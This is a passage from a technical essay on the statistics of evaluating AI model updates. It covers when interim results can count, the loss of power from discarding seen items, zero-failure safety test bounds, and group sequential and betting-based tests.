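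Test items that share a subject can usually be split between stages without harm. Qiu grouped MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within the groups, but this caused no problem once every sample had the same mix of groups. A developer can therefore put algebra questions in both stages if each stage has the planned share of algebra. How to treat repositories depends on where the model will be used. If it will only ever work on those 12 repositories, the developer can treat them like subjects. If it will work on other people's code, the 12 are a sample, and all the items from a repository have to go in the same stage.

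Keeping groups whole leaves fewer independent units in each stage, and standard errors become unreliable when there are very few. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories and estimated the uncertainty from those tasks alone, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. A suite with 12 large groups is a poor candidate for splitting, no matter how many items it has.

### What happened to the model after the look

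Item-wise separation determines which results belong together. Whether the first-stage results can count toward the final verdict depends on what the developer did to the model between the stages, which gives three cases.

(a) The model is frozen, and only the evaluation changes. The developer may add items, stop early or drop any category the plan allows it to drop, but must keep the prompt, tools and sampling settings fixed along with the model's weights, since changing any of them can change the answers. This matches an adaptive trial of one drug. The first-stage scores describe the model that the developer may deploy, so they can count toward the final result, provided the final test accounts for the interim look.

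(b) The developer selects one of several versions that already existed, as a trial does when it drops one of two doses. The early results still describe the chosen version, but they tend to overstate its performance, because a version can win partly by luck. Suppose five new versions are all exactly as good as the deployed model, and their measured gains vary independently. After 200 items, the best of the five will on average show a gain of 4.1 points, and there is a 12% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than the deployed model. Real versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this bias the winner's curse and propose a way to report performance that allows for it. The interim items may count if the analysis corrects for the selection.

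(c) The developer alters the model using the interim results. The old scores then describe a model that nobody intends to deploy, as if a drug company had changed the molecule halfway through a trial. Running the altered model on the old items does not solve the problem, because the results on those items helped determine the changes.

Suppose a developer reads the failures on 200 items and rewrites the prompt. The new prompt fixes 20 of those items through details that occur nowhere else, such as an ambiguous date format in one template, and has no effect on other questions. If the two models were otherwise equal, a rerun on the same items will show an average gain of 10 points, or 2.8 standard errors, although the true gain is roughly zero. If the developer adds 200 fresh items and pools all 400, the expected gain falls to 5 points. The threshold for 400 items is 4.9 points, so the prompt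 still has about an even chance of passing.

The unseen-only rule follows from this last case. The final test may use only items that the developer had not run before the look. It must also exclude items related to those already run, since an unrun variant of a familiar template is not really unseen. The rule is justified because the results changed the model. It is stricter than patient-wise separation, and clinical trials are not a precedent for it, since they go on counting their early patients.

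Most changes may be less narrow. A developer who finds that the model is weak at arithmetic with dates, and trains it on thousands of new examples, has probably made a real improvement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that adapting a model to test data does not always invalidate the inference from its test score to its general performance, although the error bounds may become much wider. How much wider depends on how much information passed from the items to the model, and nobody can measure that after a team has spent a week reading transcripts. Without a limit on that information, the safe course is to use fresh items.

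Such a limit can exist if the developer sets it up beforehand. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and they separate three sources of false improvements. The first two, picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds, would cause errors even if every test used fresh items. The third, adaptive dependence, arises when earlier results on the same items influence the design of later candidates. Their method can reuse items, as an exception to the unseen-only rule, because the process that designs new candidates receives no feedback except which candidate, if any, won.

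Training a model after seeing the results can still count as selecting a version rather than altering one, if the training was fixed in advance. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who uses a set of items to choose the best of several models, trains the winner further, and wants to test the update on the same items. They prove that the test can keep its error rate if the developer fixed the training data, recipe and random seed for every possible winner before seeing the results. The updated model did not exist when the developer saw the results, but they could affect only which of the planned updates was used. Chen and Li also give an example in which the guarantee fails because the developer used the items to choose the update. By the same reasoning, a developer who chooses among three prompts written last month is selecting a version, but writing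 a fourth after reading the failures is alteration.

### Models that change and items that last

A drug company can keep its product the same throughout a trial, but a developer who rents a model from another company may not be able to. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for makers of medical devices, lists changes in third-party, general-purpose models among the risks to a device's performance. Zhou and colleagues warn that the models they tested through online services may change over time, and they had no way to detect such changes during their study.

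If a provider updates the model between the two stages, the early scores are out of date even though the developer changed nothing. This partly resembles case (c). But as long as the provider never saw the items or the results, the update doesn't depend on them, so the developer can rerun the first-stage items on the new version and use those scores for p₁ instead of discarding the items. The developer has to notice the change, which is a reason to record the exact version at every run and to use a fixed version where the provider offers one.

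A developer can also give the same 400 questions to every new model for years, whereas a patient who has taken a drug cannot become untreated again for the next trial. Reusing items saves money, but it gradually turns a sound evaluation into case (c). The developer may freeze this year's model during its evaluation and then use its failures to plan next year's training. All those items are then no longer unseen for next year's model, even any held in reserve for this year's final verdict. Whether an item is unseen therefore depends on the model, and a developer needs to record which results reached the people or programs that built it.

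IMDRF's draft similarly suggests that manufacturers track how often they use a medical dataset, and notes that overuse can be a reason to retire the data early. Evaluators can also hide the items from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported on a NIST programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. This protects the items from being copied into training data, but a developer who receives detailed scores after every submission can still use those scores to adapt the next model to the items.

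## How much power is lost when interim items are discarded

A developer who changes the model after an interim look and follows the unseen-only rule has fewer items left for the final verdict than the suite contained. If no new items are available, the loss of power is easy to calculate.

In the running example, a true gain of 7 points on 400 items gives an expected test statistic of 2.8. Discarding a share f of the items multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − f), which multiplies the expected statistic by √(1 − f). The power is then

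Φ( 2.8 × √(1 − f) − 1.96 )

| Share discarded | Items left | Power for a true gain of 7 points | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Unseen items needed to restore the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80% | 7.0 points | 0 |
| 10% | 360 | 76% | 7.4 points | 40 |
| 20% | 320 | 71% | 7.8 points | 80 |
| 25% | 300 | 68% | 8.1 points | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 51% | 9.9 points | 200 |
| 75% | 100 | 29% | 14.0 points | 300 |

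Discarding the first 40 items lowers power by about 4 percentage points, which many developers would gladly accept in order to read some results. Discarding half the suite leaves a good model with only about a 50% chance of passing, because the expected statistic, 1.98, is then almost equal to the threshold.

The last column applies to a developer who can still get new items from the same population. A developer who expects to use half of the suite on early looks would need to start with 800 items, and one who expects to use three quarters would need 1,600.

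Discarding items matters less if the suite was larger than necessary. For a true gain of 10 points, 400 items give 98% power and 200 items still give 81%. A developer who cares only about gains that large can discard half the suite and still meet the usual 80% target.

All these figures assume that the standard error is correct, which it may not be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the planned standard error of 2.5 points were 40% too small, the true value would be 4.2 points. A test using the correct standard error would then have only 39% power with all 400 items, and 22% with half of them.

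When items come in related groups, even a small interim look can remove much of the suite. In a suite of 80 groups with five items each, if the developer reads 40 items from 40 different groups, the unseen-only rule removes all 40 groups, or half the suite. Reading 40 items from eight complete groups removes only a tenth. Drawing whole groups also lets the developer estimate how the items in a group vary together, which is why Miller recommends it when using part of a suite to estimate variances.

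### When the aim is to find no failures

Many safety tests evaluate a single model. The developer runs a set of prompts, sees no harmful answers, and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. Discarding items raises this upper bound in inverse proportion to the number of items kept, which is a greater loss than the square-root loss described above.

With a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

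1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.99% after 300 items with no failures and 1.98% after 150. Discarding half the items doubles this limit but raises the smallest detectable gain in a comparison by only 41%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which examines tests that try to provoke harmful answers, gives limits of 0.57% for 520 prompts with no failures and 0.14% for 2,100.

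If the standard for deployment is a failure rate below 1%, the developer needs at least 299 clean items. No result on 150 items can meet that standard, so the test's power is zero however safe the model is. If the developer approved the model on 150 clean items anyway, a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 22% chance of passing, up from 4.9% with 300 items.

The problem is larger for rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark with 313 prompts. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

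A zero-failure test can also reject a model that should pass. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes a 299-item test only 74% of the time. The developer can raise that to 92% by allowing one failure, but must then run 473 items to support the same 1% limit. If the developer starts with 473 unseen items and discards 174 after an early look, the remaining 299 are enough only for the zero-failure test.

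As before, n must be the number of independent units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an automated evaluator and recorded no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gave 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper based its verdict on the 20 components. If 300 prompts come from 20 templates and a model tends to fail on a whole template at once, a run with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate closer to 14% than 1%.

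Running the other 150 prompts twice would make up for the 150 lost ones if every prompt had the same small chance of failing on each run, because the 300 runs would then be 300 separate trials. If the failures all come from a few prompts that fail every time, the second run adds nothing. Real models seem to fall between these two cases, often closer to the second. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and found that a single answer agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

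Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of the failure probability stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. But repeated runs only make the estimates for tested prompts more precise, and provide little information about untested prompts.

### When an early look pays for itself

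The power table makes every early look seem like a loss because it doesn't account for the chance that the final test would have gone wrong without that look.

Suppose the program that extracts answers from a model's output cannot read a format that only the new model uses. It marks correct answers wrong on 5% of the items, so a true gain of 7 points shows up as 2. Running all 400 items then gives the new model only a 12% chance of approval. Someone who read 40 of the transcripts first would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one affected item. They could then repair the program, discard those 40 items because the repair changes the scoring rule, and run the other 360 with 76% power.

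Whether the look is worthwhile depends on how likely such a fault is. The next table gives the overall probability that the good model is approved, assuming the developer notices the fault if it affects any item they read.

| Items read early and discarded | Fault has a 2% chance | Fault has a 10% chance | Fault has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | 77% | 76% | 71% |
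| 40 | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| 80 | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| 200 | 51% | 51% | 51% |

For a suite that has already tested many models, it is best to read no interim items. For a new suite, reading 20 to 40 items can add a good deal of power, but reading half the suite is a poor choice in every column. When a fault is harder to notice, the best number of items to read is larger and the benefit is smaller. If the reader recognized only one affected item in five, and the fault had a 30% chance of being present, it would be best to read about 60 items, which would raise the probability of approval only from 60% to 63%. Practice items from outside the suite would reveal many of the same faults without using up any of the 400.

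An early look can also make up for the lost power if the developer uses it to improve the model. After discarding 80 items, the developer needs a true gain of 7.8 points to have 80% power (see the first table). That is 0.8 points more than with the full set, so a change that adds 0.8 points restores the lost power. After discarding 200 items, the change has to add 2.9 points. These figures cover only the chance of approval, and a better model is also valuable in itself.

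Using an early look to set the final test's size is harder to justify. That size is proportional to the variance of the per-item difference, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. If the two models get different scores on a quarter of the items, an estimate from 40 items is typically off by about 27%, and one from 100 items by 17%. Wang's rule of thumb, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), may be as accurate without using any unseen items.

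Statisticians face a similar choice when they use part of a dataset to decide what to test and the rest to test it. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated datasets of 200 observations and used 50%, 75% or 90% of each dataset to identify groups with different averages. Using a larger share identified the groups more accurately but widened the confidence intervals for the averages.

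The loss of precision can exceed what the square-root rule predicts if the final analysis has to estimate many quantities at once. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, used 200 observations to study 30 possible predictors. When they used three quarters of the observations to choose predictors, only 50 remained for estimating the effects, and the intervals became very wide. If the analysis kept all 30 predictors, the usual formula for randomly drawn predictors implies that going from 200 observations to 50 would roughly triple the standard errors, while the square-root rule predicts a doubling. An AI evaluation avoids this extra loss if its final verdict rests on one average difference, but not if it adjusts for dozens of item characteristics.

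### Getting power back without the seen items

A developer with 200 unseen items can run each more than once. This helps to the extent that a model's answers to the same question vary.

Part of the variance in the per-item difference comes from the choice of items, and part comes from the models answering the same item differently on different runs. Averaging K runs divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first. In the running example, the total variance is 0.25. If half of it comes from differences between runs, ten runs per item reduce the total to 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.1375. The standard error on 200 items then falls from 3.5 points to 2.6, and power rises from 51% to 76%. Unlimited runs would raise power to 80%, the same as a single run of the full suite.

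The table gives the power with 200 unseen items for other cases.

| Runs per item | No variance between runs | 20% between runs | 50% between runs | 80% between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 55% | 63% | 72% |
| 5 | 51% | 58% | 72% | 91% |
| 10 | 51% | 59% | 76% | 96% |

Wang's measurements suggest that comparisons of two language models often belong on the right-hand side. After the shared difficulty was subtracted, results usually varied more between runs than between items. On MATH-500, differences between runs typically accounted for at least 80% of the variance.

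Repeated runs help much less when a test compares one model with a fixed pass mark, because nothing cancels the differences in difficulty between items. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between runs of the same model, which implies that only 26% of the variance lay between runs. If such a test had 80% power, discarding half its items would reduce that to 51%, and running the remaining items ten times would raise it to about 62%.

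Even with repeated runs, discarding items reduces power. In the example where half the variance lies between runs, ten runs on all 400 items would have given 97% power, and discarding 200 of them lowers that by about 20 percentage points. Repetition also takes more computation. Ten runs of two models on 200 items produce 4,000 answers, compared with 800 for one run of the original suite. But if an expert takes an hour to write each item, the extra answers may well be cheaper than replacement items.

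For some multiple-choice tests, the developer can remove the variation between runs without repeating the test. Miller suggests scoring each item by the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, instead of sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong. If the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, this cuts the variance of one model's score by two thirds. The method doesn't work when the model has to reason in writing before it answers.

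Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, does not help reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at a low and a high temperature. The low setting moved noise from the runs to the items, where repeating the runs cannot reduce it. In Miller's worked example with true-or-false questions, removing the randomness triples the variance between items. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average score, so the test would no longer describe the model people will use.

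Wang imagines two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. A single run would almost never distinguish them, but averaging enough runs would make the difference statistically significant, even if it mattered little to users. A developer who relies on repeated runs should therefore decide in advance how large a gain justifies deployment.

#### Keeping both models on the same items

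All the calculations so far assume a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same items. After an interim look, the developer already has the deployed model's scores on the old items and may want to save money by running only the new model on the unseen ones, which would break the pairing. If the two scores came from separate sets of 200 items, the standard error would be 5 points instead of 3.5, and the power would fall from 51% to 29%, the same loss as from discarding half of the remaining items.

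Pairing and averaging work especially well together. In Wang's example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

#### Keeping the mix of subjects fixed

Stratification means dividing the items by subject or difficulty and drawing a planned number from each category. It removes the variance that comes from drawing too many easy or hard items. The test benefits only if the standard error is calculated within the categories.

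Stratification can have a large benefit when a score is compared with a pass mark. Qiu found a correlation of 0.40 within categories of MATH-500, which implies that stratification would remove about 40% of the variance in that model's score. A test whose power had fallen from 80% to 51% would recover to about 72%.

When the test compares two models, pairing already removes most of the effect of differences in item difficulty. Suppose the new model is 17 points better on half the items and 3 points worse on the other half. Even this wide gap accounts for only 4% of the variance in the per-item difference, so stratification would raise power only from 51% to 52%.

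The planned mix is still worth protecting, because an interim analysis can use up every item in a category. Something similar happened in simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, where some groups had no observations left for the final analysis, so the confidence intervals for those groups ran from minus infinity to plus infinity.

### The objection that discarding wastes information

Many statisticians would say that the developer in these examples is discarding evidence unnecessarily. Early data usually still contain information that the decision based on them did not use up.

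Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, give an example with two independent measurements of the same unknown quantity, each with a standard error of 1. The analyst estimates the quantity only if the first measurement is above 3. Data splitting, which corresponds to the unseen-only rule, discards the first measurement, so the 95% confidence interval uses only the second and extends 1.96 on either side of it.

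Data carving uses both measurements but accounts for the fact that the first had to exceed 3. It calculates how the sum of the two would vary among cases where the first exceeds 3. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement would almost always pass, so the condition hardly matters and the analyst effectively has two measurements. The interval from splitting is then about 41% longer than necessary, since √2 is 1.41. If the true value is far below 3, a first measurement that passes will nearly always be just above 3, whatever the exact true value. It therefore provides almost no information about that value, and carving does little better than splitting.

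The same idea applies to the 400-item suite if the developer continues after 200 items only when the new model is ahead, and leaves the model unchanged. Half of all worthless upgrades stop there, but the rest continue with a lead they got by chance. Carving corrects for this by raising the threshold for the pooled result from 1.96 standard errors to 2.24, so that 2.5% of the worthless upgrades that continue pass. A model that is truly 7 points better passes in 71% of evaluations, compared with 50% if the final test uses only the second 200 items.

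Fithian and colleagues also prove that tests based on splitting are inadmissible under fairly broad conditions. This means that some other test with the same cap on false positives is at least as powerful for every possible true effect and more powerful for at least one. The proof covers two-sided tests in a large family of standard statistical models, and it requires the two parts of the data to be independent and governed by the same unknown parameters.

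In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) take the objection further by treating the early decision and the final test as one procedure, judged only by its overall errors. By that standard, a method designed for every hypothesis the analyst might have tested can always match the power of splitting or carving, and sometimes exceed it.

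In the example, a developer who abandons the evaluation if the new model is behind after 200 items, and otherwise applies the ordinary threshold of 1.96 to all 400, approves the good model 80% of the time. The false-pass rate over all evaluations stays just under 2.5%, but among the worthless upgrades that continue, 4.9% pass. Fithian and colleagues would object to that figure, since they want the guarantee to hold for the tests that analysts actually carry out. The overall rate seems more relevant to a deployment decision, because users suffer from the bad models a developer releases, regardless of how many others the developer dropped halfway.

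#### Why splitting survives the objection

Carving needs an explicit selection rule because the correction depends on it. In the examples, the rule was "continue if the first result is above 3" or "continue if the new model is ahead". *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives a formula that shows this dependence. If journals publish a study only when its p-value is below 0.05, the corrected p-value is the published one divided by 0.05, so 0.01 becomes 0.2.

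The gain can be considerable when the rule is known or assumed. Sood applied a carving method to 92 pairs of psychology studies, each an original and its replication. Combining the two studies while correcting for publication bias gave 47 significant results, compared with 34 from the replications alone. Nobody knows how many of the extra 13 effects are real, but the comparison shows how much evidence an analyst may give up by ignoring the originals.

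A developer who spends a week reading failures and then rewrites a prompt has no such rule. To carve, they would have to say what prompt they would have written after every other possible set of results. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about unrecorded exploratory analysis, and they count the freedom to explore as one of the main advantages of splitting. The correction can be difficult even with a precise rule. Rasines and Young note that the calculations are often very complicated, and Neufeld and colleagues add that software for carving is not generally available.

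Goeman and Solari's alternative has a similar problem. It requires a list of every hypothesis the analyst might have tested, and they acknowledge that this list is unknown when a person chooses freely after looking at half the data. A developer's list would have to include every prompt that anyone on the team might have written.

Other methods split the information within each observation by adding random noise to create one version for exploring and another for testing. Neufeld and colleagues explain that a single right-or-wrong score cannot be split into two independent parts this way. The number of correct answers across several runs of an item can be, but this amounts to using some runs early and the rest later. Runs of the same item are not independent evidence for a claim about new questions.

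A more basic limit is that the inadmissibility theorem requires both parts of the data to describe the same unknown quantity. A frozen model meets this requirement, so the objection is right in that case. A developer who discards valid early results loses power for no good reason, since a combination test can use them. Once the developer has rewritten the prompt or retrained the model, the requirement fails, and the theorem no longer shows that a better test exists. The old scores may still give some indication of how the new version will perform, but using them as evidence would require assuming how much the change affected performance, which is what the final test is meant to measure.

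## Tests that count interim items when the model has not changed

If the developer does not change the new model after an interim look, the final test can count the early items as long as it adjusts for the look. Several kinds of test do this, and they differ in how much the developer may change the evaluation after the look and in how many extra items that flexibility requires.

### Enlarging the second stage

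A combination test suits a developer who may want a larger evaluation than planned. In the running example, the developer plans two stages of 200 items and gives them equal weight before running anything. After the first stage, the developer may read the transcripts, check the budget and choose any size for the second. The new items produce their own p-value, and the inverse-normal formula from clinical trials merges it with the first one. With equal weights, the formula reduces to

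Z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

where z₁ and z₂ are the gains in the two stages, each divided by its standard error. The model passes if Z exceeds 1.96.

By then the developer usually knows the first-stage result, unlike the team in a survival trial, and can calculate exactly what gain the new model needs in the second stage. For example, after an interim gain of 3 points, the model must gain 6.8 points on 200 further items, or 3.9 points on 600.

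Suppose the developer runs 600 further items and the true gain is 5 points.

| Final test | Items counted | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, no enlargement | 400 | 52% |
| Unseen items only | 600 | 69% |
| Combination test | 800 | 78% |
| Simple pooling | 800 | 81% |

Simple pooling has the most power, but it is valid only if the developer would have run 600 further items regardless of what the first 200 showed. Suppose instead that the developer runs 200 more items after an interim gain of at least 5 points and 600 more after a smaller gain. Then 3.1% of worthless upgrades pass under pooling, while the rate under the combination test stays at 2.5%.

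The combination test has 3 percentage points less power than pooling because its weights are fixed, as in the enlarged cancer trial. Each early item counts as much as 1.73 later ones, so the 800 items provide only as much information as 746 equally weighted items would.

The unequal weighting can also produce results that are hard to explain. If the new model gains 1 point on the first 200 items and 4.8 points on the next 600, its overall gain is 3.85 points, or 2.18 standard errors. An ordinary 800-item test would approve the model. The combination test gives Z = 1.86 and rejects the model because it puts so much weight on the first 200 items, where the gain was small.

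A developer who expects to enlarge the second stage can choose weights that match the larger size. With squared weights of ¼ and ¾, an evaluation with 200 items in the first stage and 600 in the second loses no power. If the developer then keeps the second stage at 200 items, the 400 items give the same power as 373 equally weighted items.

### Choosing among versions that already exist

The combination test can also handle several versions of a new model, if they all existed before the interim look. Suppose the developer runs versions A and B on the first 200 items, A scores higher, and only A goes on to the second stage. Testing A as if it had been the only candidate would be too lenient, because A may have scored higher by luck.

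Closed testing corrects for this by requiring A to pass two tests. One tests the null hypothesis that A is no better than the deployed model, and the other tests the joint null hypothesis that neither A nor B is better. If neither version is better, the developer can approve one only by wrongly rejecting the joint hypothesis, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If only B is better, approving A requires wrongly rejecting A's own null hypothesis, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time.

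*Designing an adaptive trial with treatment selection and a survival endpoint* (Jennison, Jenkins and Stone, 2019) sets out the procedure for a cancer trial that drops one of two dosing schedules, A or B. Each test combines a first-stage and a second-stage result. For the joint hypothesis, the first-stage p-value has to reflect both schedules. Simes's method uses either twice the lower of the two schedules' p-values or the higher one, whichever is smaller. If B is dropped, the second-stage p-value is A's.

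Suppose A gains 6 points and B gains 2 on the first 200 items, and A then gains 5 points on 200 new items. A's own test gives Z = 2.20, above the threshold of 1.96. For the joint hypothesis, Simes's method raises the first-stage p-value from 0.045 to 0.090, which lowers Z to 1.95, so A narrowly fails.

Dunnett's test is less strict because it accounts for the overlap between the two comparisons. Both versions are compared with the same deployed model on the same items, so their measured gains tend to be correlated. If the three models are equally similar to one another, the correlation is 0.5, the first-stage p-value is 0.079, and Z is 2.00, so A passes. The developer has to choose between the two methods beforehand. The 200 new items alone would not have been enough under either method, since a gain of 5 points on 200 items is only 1.41 standard errors.

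With five versions, closed testing requires the selected version to pass a test for every group of versions that includes it, 16 in all. If the developer uses Dunnett's test and always selects the interim leader, the test covering all five versions is the strictest, so passing that one is enough.

In trials, dropping a treatment can increase power. Jennison and colleagues simulated a trial of two treatment schedules, only one of which worked. Dropping the apparently weaker schedule halfway through raised the chance of selecting the effective one and confirming its benefit, from 78% to 86%. Later patients went only to the selected schedule and the control, so both groups were larger. When the second schedule was two-thirds as effective as the first, dropping the apparently weaker one hardly changed the chance of confirming the better one.

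An AI evaluation gains less, because every version can answer every item. The developer does save computation. Running five versions and the deployed model on 400 items takes 2,400 answers, compared with 1,600 if four versions drop out halfway. The interim comparison must also be a good guide to the final result. In the simulations, the team chose partly by how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, and when this was a poor indicator of survival, the adaptive trial did worse than the ordinary one (68% against 78%). A developer who selects versions with a cheap automatic grader and tests the winner with human graders runs a similar risk.

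### Stopping at planned looks

Unlike the tests so far, a group sequential test lets the developer approve a model after the first 200 items. The developer fixes the number of looks, the items at each look, and a passing threshold for each. The thresholds are high enough that a worthless upgrade has a 2.5% chance of exceeding at least one of them.

Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.178 standard errors for two equally spaced looks. O'Brien and Fleming's version lowers the threshold from 2.797 at the first look to 1.977 at the second. Jennison and Turnbull's standard textbook, *Group Sequential Methods with Applications to Clinical Trials* (1999), tabulates these values and the extra sample size each design needs. For a true gain of 7 points, a test with 80% power needs at most 0.8% more items under O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds and 11% more under Pocock's.

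| Test | Gain needed at 200 items | Gain needed at 400 items | Power with 400 items | Maximum items for 80% power | Average items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | None possible | 4.9 points | 80% | 400 | 400 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 9.9 points | 4.9 points | 80% | 403 | 361 |
| Pocock | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 76% | 444 | 341 |

In the last two columns, the suite can grow slightly, and the interim look is still halfway through. The averages apply when the new model really is 7 points better. O'Brien and Fleming's test loses almost no power and seems the natural choice for a developer with a fixed pool of items. Pocock's test saves more when items are expensive and early approval is valuable.

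The developer may still abandon an unpromising model at any time. But adding a third look because the second was a near miss, or extending the evaluation beyond its planned maximum, breaks the guarantee.

#### The case against enlarging a test midway

The efficiency objection to enlarging trials like VALOR also applies to evaluations. Tsiatis and Mehta (2003), in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials*, showed how to construct, for any such adaptive design, a group sequential test that tends to reach the right verdict earlier. Jennison and Turnbull made a similar case in 2003 and 2006. Part of the problem is the fixed weights, and another part is that the decision to enlarge is based on a noisy interim estimate, so the trial often grows when it doesn't need to and stays small when it should grow.

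To see the effect in the running example, suppose one developer runs 200 items, then adds 200 more if the gain so far is at least 5 points and 600 more otherwise, and uses the combination test. Another developer plans an O'Brien–Fleming test with analyses after 303 and 606 items.

| True gain | Enlarged after the look: chance of approval | Average items | O'Brien–Fleming: chance of approval | Average items |
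|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 768 | 2.5% | 606 |
| 5 points | 69% | 600 | 69% | 562 |
| 7 points | 91% | 514 | 93% | 497 |

The planned test does at least as well in every row with fewer items. The difference is largest for a worthless model, because the first developer enlarges most evaluations of such models. Either plan would save many items by abandoning a model that is behind at the interim look. A better rule for enlarging evaluations would narrow the remaining gap, though Jennison and Turnbull found in 2006 that even the best adaptive rules improve only slightly on the best group sequential tests.

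So when 606 suitable items already exist, the group sequential test is the better plan. As with VALOR, the argument for it is weaker when nobody can commit to the larger size at the outset, for instance because experts must write each item. The combination test also remains valid if the plan changes for unforeseen reasons. Group sequential looks work best as the default, with the combination test as a fallback.

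#### How much early stopping saves in practice

Arviv and colleagues applied Pocock-type thresholds to their 206 vision-language models, checking the results after 600 examples and again after every further 100. The 80% saving mentioned earlier came from estimating a single model's score. Deciding whether one model should replace another is harder. They simulated that decision by requiring the new model to be at least 2 points better and stopping the test once this was clear or had become unlikely. Across 100 random pairs from the top 15 models, this saved 37% of the examples.

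The number of examples saved depends heavily on how close the models' scores are. When Arviv and colleagues asked only which of two models was better, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. New releases often improve only a little on the deployed model, so a developer should not plan on the larger savings.

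The method assumes independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. Related items violate independence unless the developer treats them as groups, as in item-wise separation. More looks also raise the threshold, from 2.18 standard errors with two looks to 2.56 with ten under Pocock's method. Comparing many models requires a further correction for the number of pairs, which Arviv and colleagues left out for simplicity.

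### Looking after every item

Anytime-valid tests don't require a schedule of interim analyses. The developer may check the results after every item, stop for any reason, or continue past the planned end.

The usual explanation uses a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each item, stakes a quarter of their current wealth on the new model outscoring the deployed one. Their wealth grows by 25% if only the new model answers correctly, shrinks by 25% if only the deployed model does, and stays the same if the two models get the same score. When the new model is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one unit.

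The gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of ever reaching 40 units by luck, according to a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. The developer can therefore approve the model as soon as the wealth reaches 40 units. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process, which is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the developer chooses to stop.

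The limit holds for any stake that depends only on past items, but the stake affects how quickly the wealth grows. If the developer expects a gain of 7 points, the best approach is a likelihood ratio. After each item, it multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result under a 7-point gain, divided by its probability under no gain. If 7 points is the true gain, the power after 400 items is approximately

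Φ((θ²/2 − ln 40)/θ) + 40 × Φ(−(θ²/2 + ln 40)/θ)

where θ = 2.8, the expected test statistic. The first term, 0.53, is the chance that the wealth is above 40 after the last item. The second, 0.13, is the chance that it reached 40 earlier and has since fallen back. Together they give 66%, compared with 80% for an ordinary test with one look at the end.

Much of the power is lost because part of the likelihood ratio test's 2.5% false-approval rate is reserved for looks after item 400, which a developer who stops there never takes. By item 400, the test has approved only 1.7% of worthless upgrades. If the developer can run up to about 535 items, the power returns to 80%, and a model that really is 7 points better needs about 320 items on average.

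The likelihood ratio also depends on a good guess of the gain. If the true gain is 3.5 points, half of what the developer expected, the logarithm of the wealth does not grow on average. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) hedges against a bad guess by averaging the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50% on each bet.

The developer also doesn't need to plan for an enlargement. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that the multiplied evidence stays valid even when the data determine the stopping point. If the developer decides to write 300 more items, the gambler continues with the existing wealth, and the test needs no stage weights.

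Khosravi and Huo extend the method to several existing models that all answer the same items, using a form of closed testing. They start with every possible ranking, including ties, and eliminate a ranking once the bets against it have won enough on average. Any claim that holds in all the remaining rankings is safe to report. In one simulation, six equally accurate models answered 2,000 items, and the results were checked after every ten. Conventional rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test, compared with 1.6% for the betting method.

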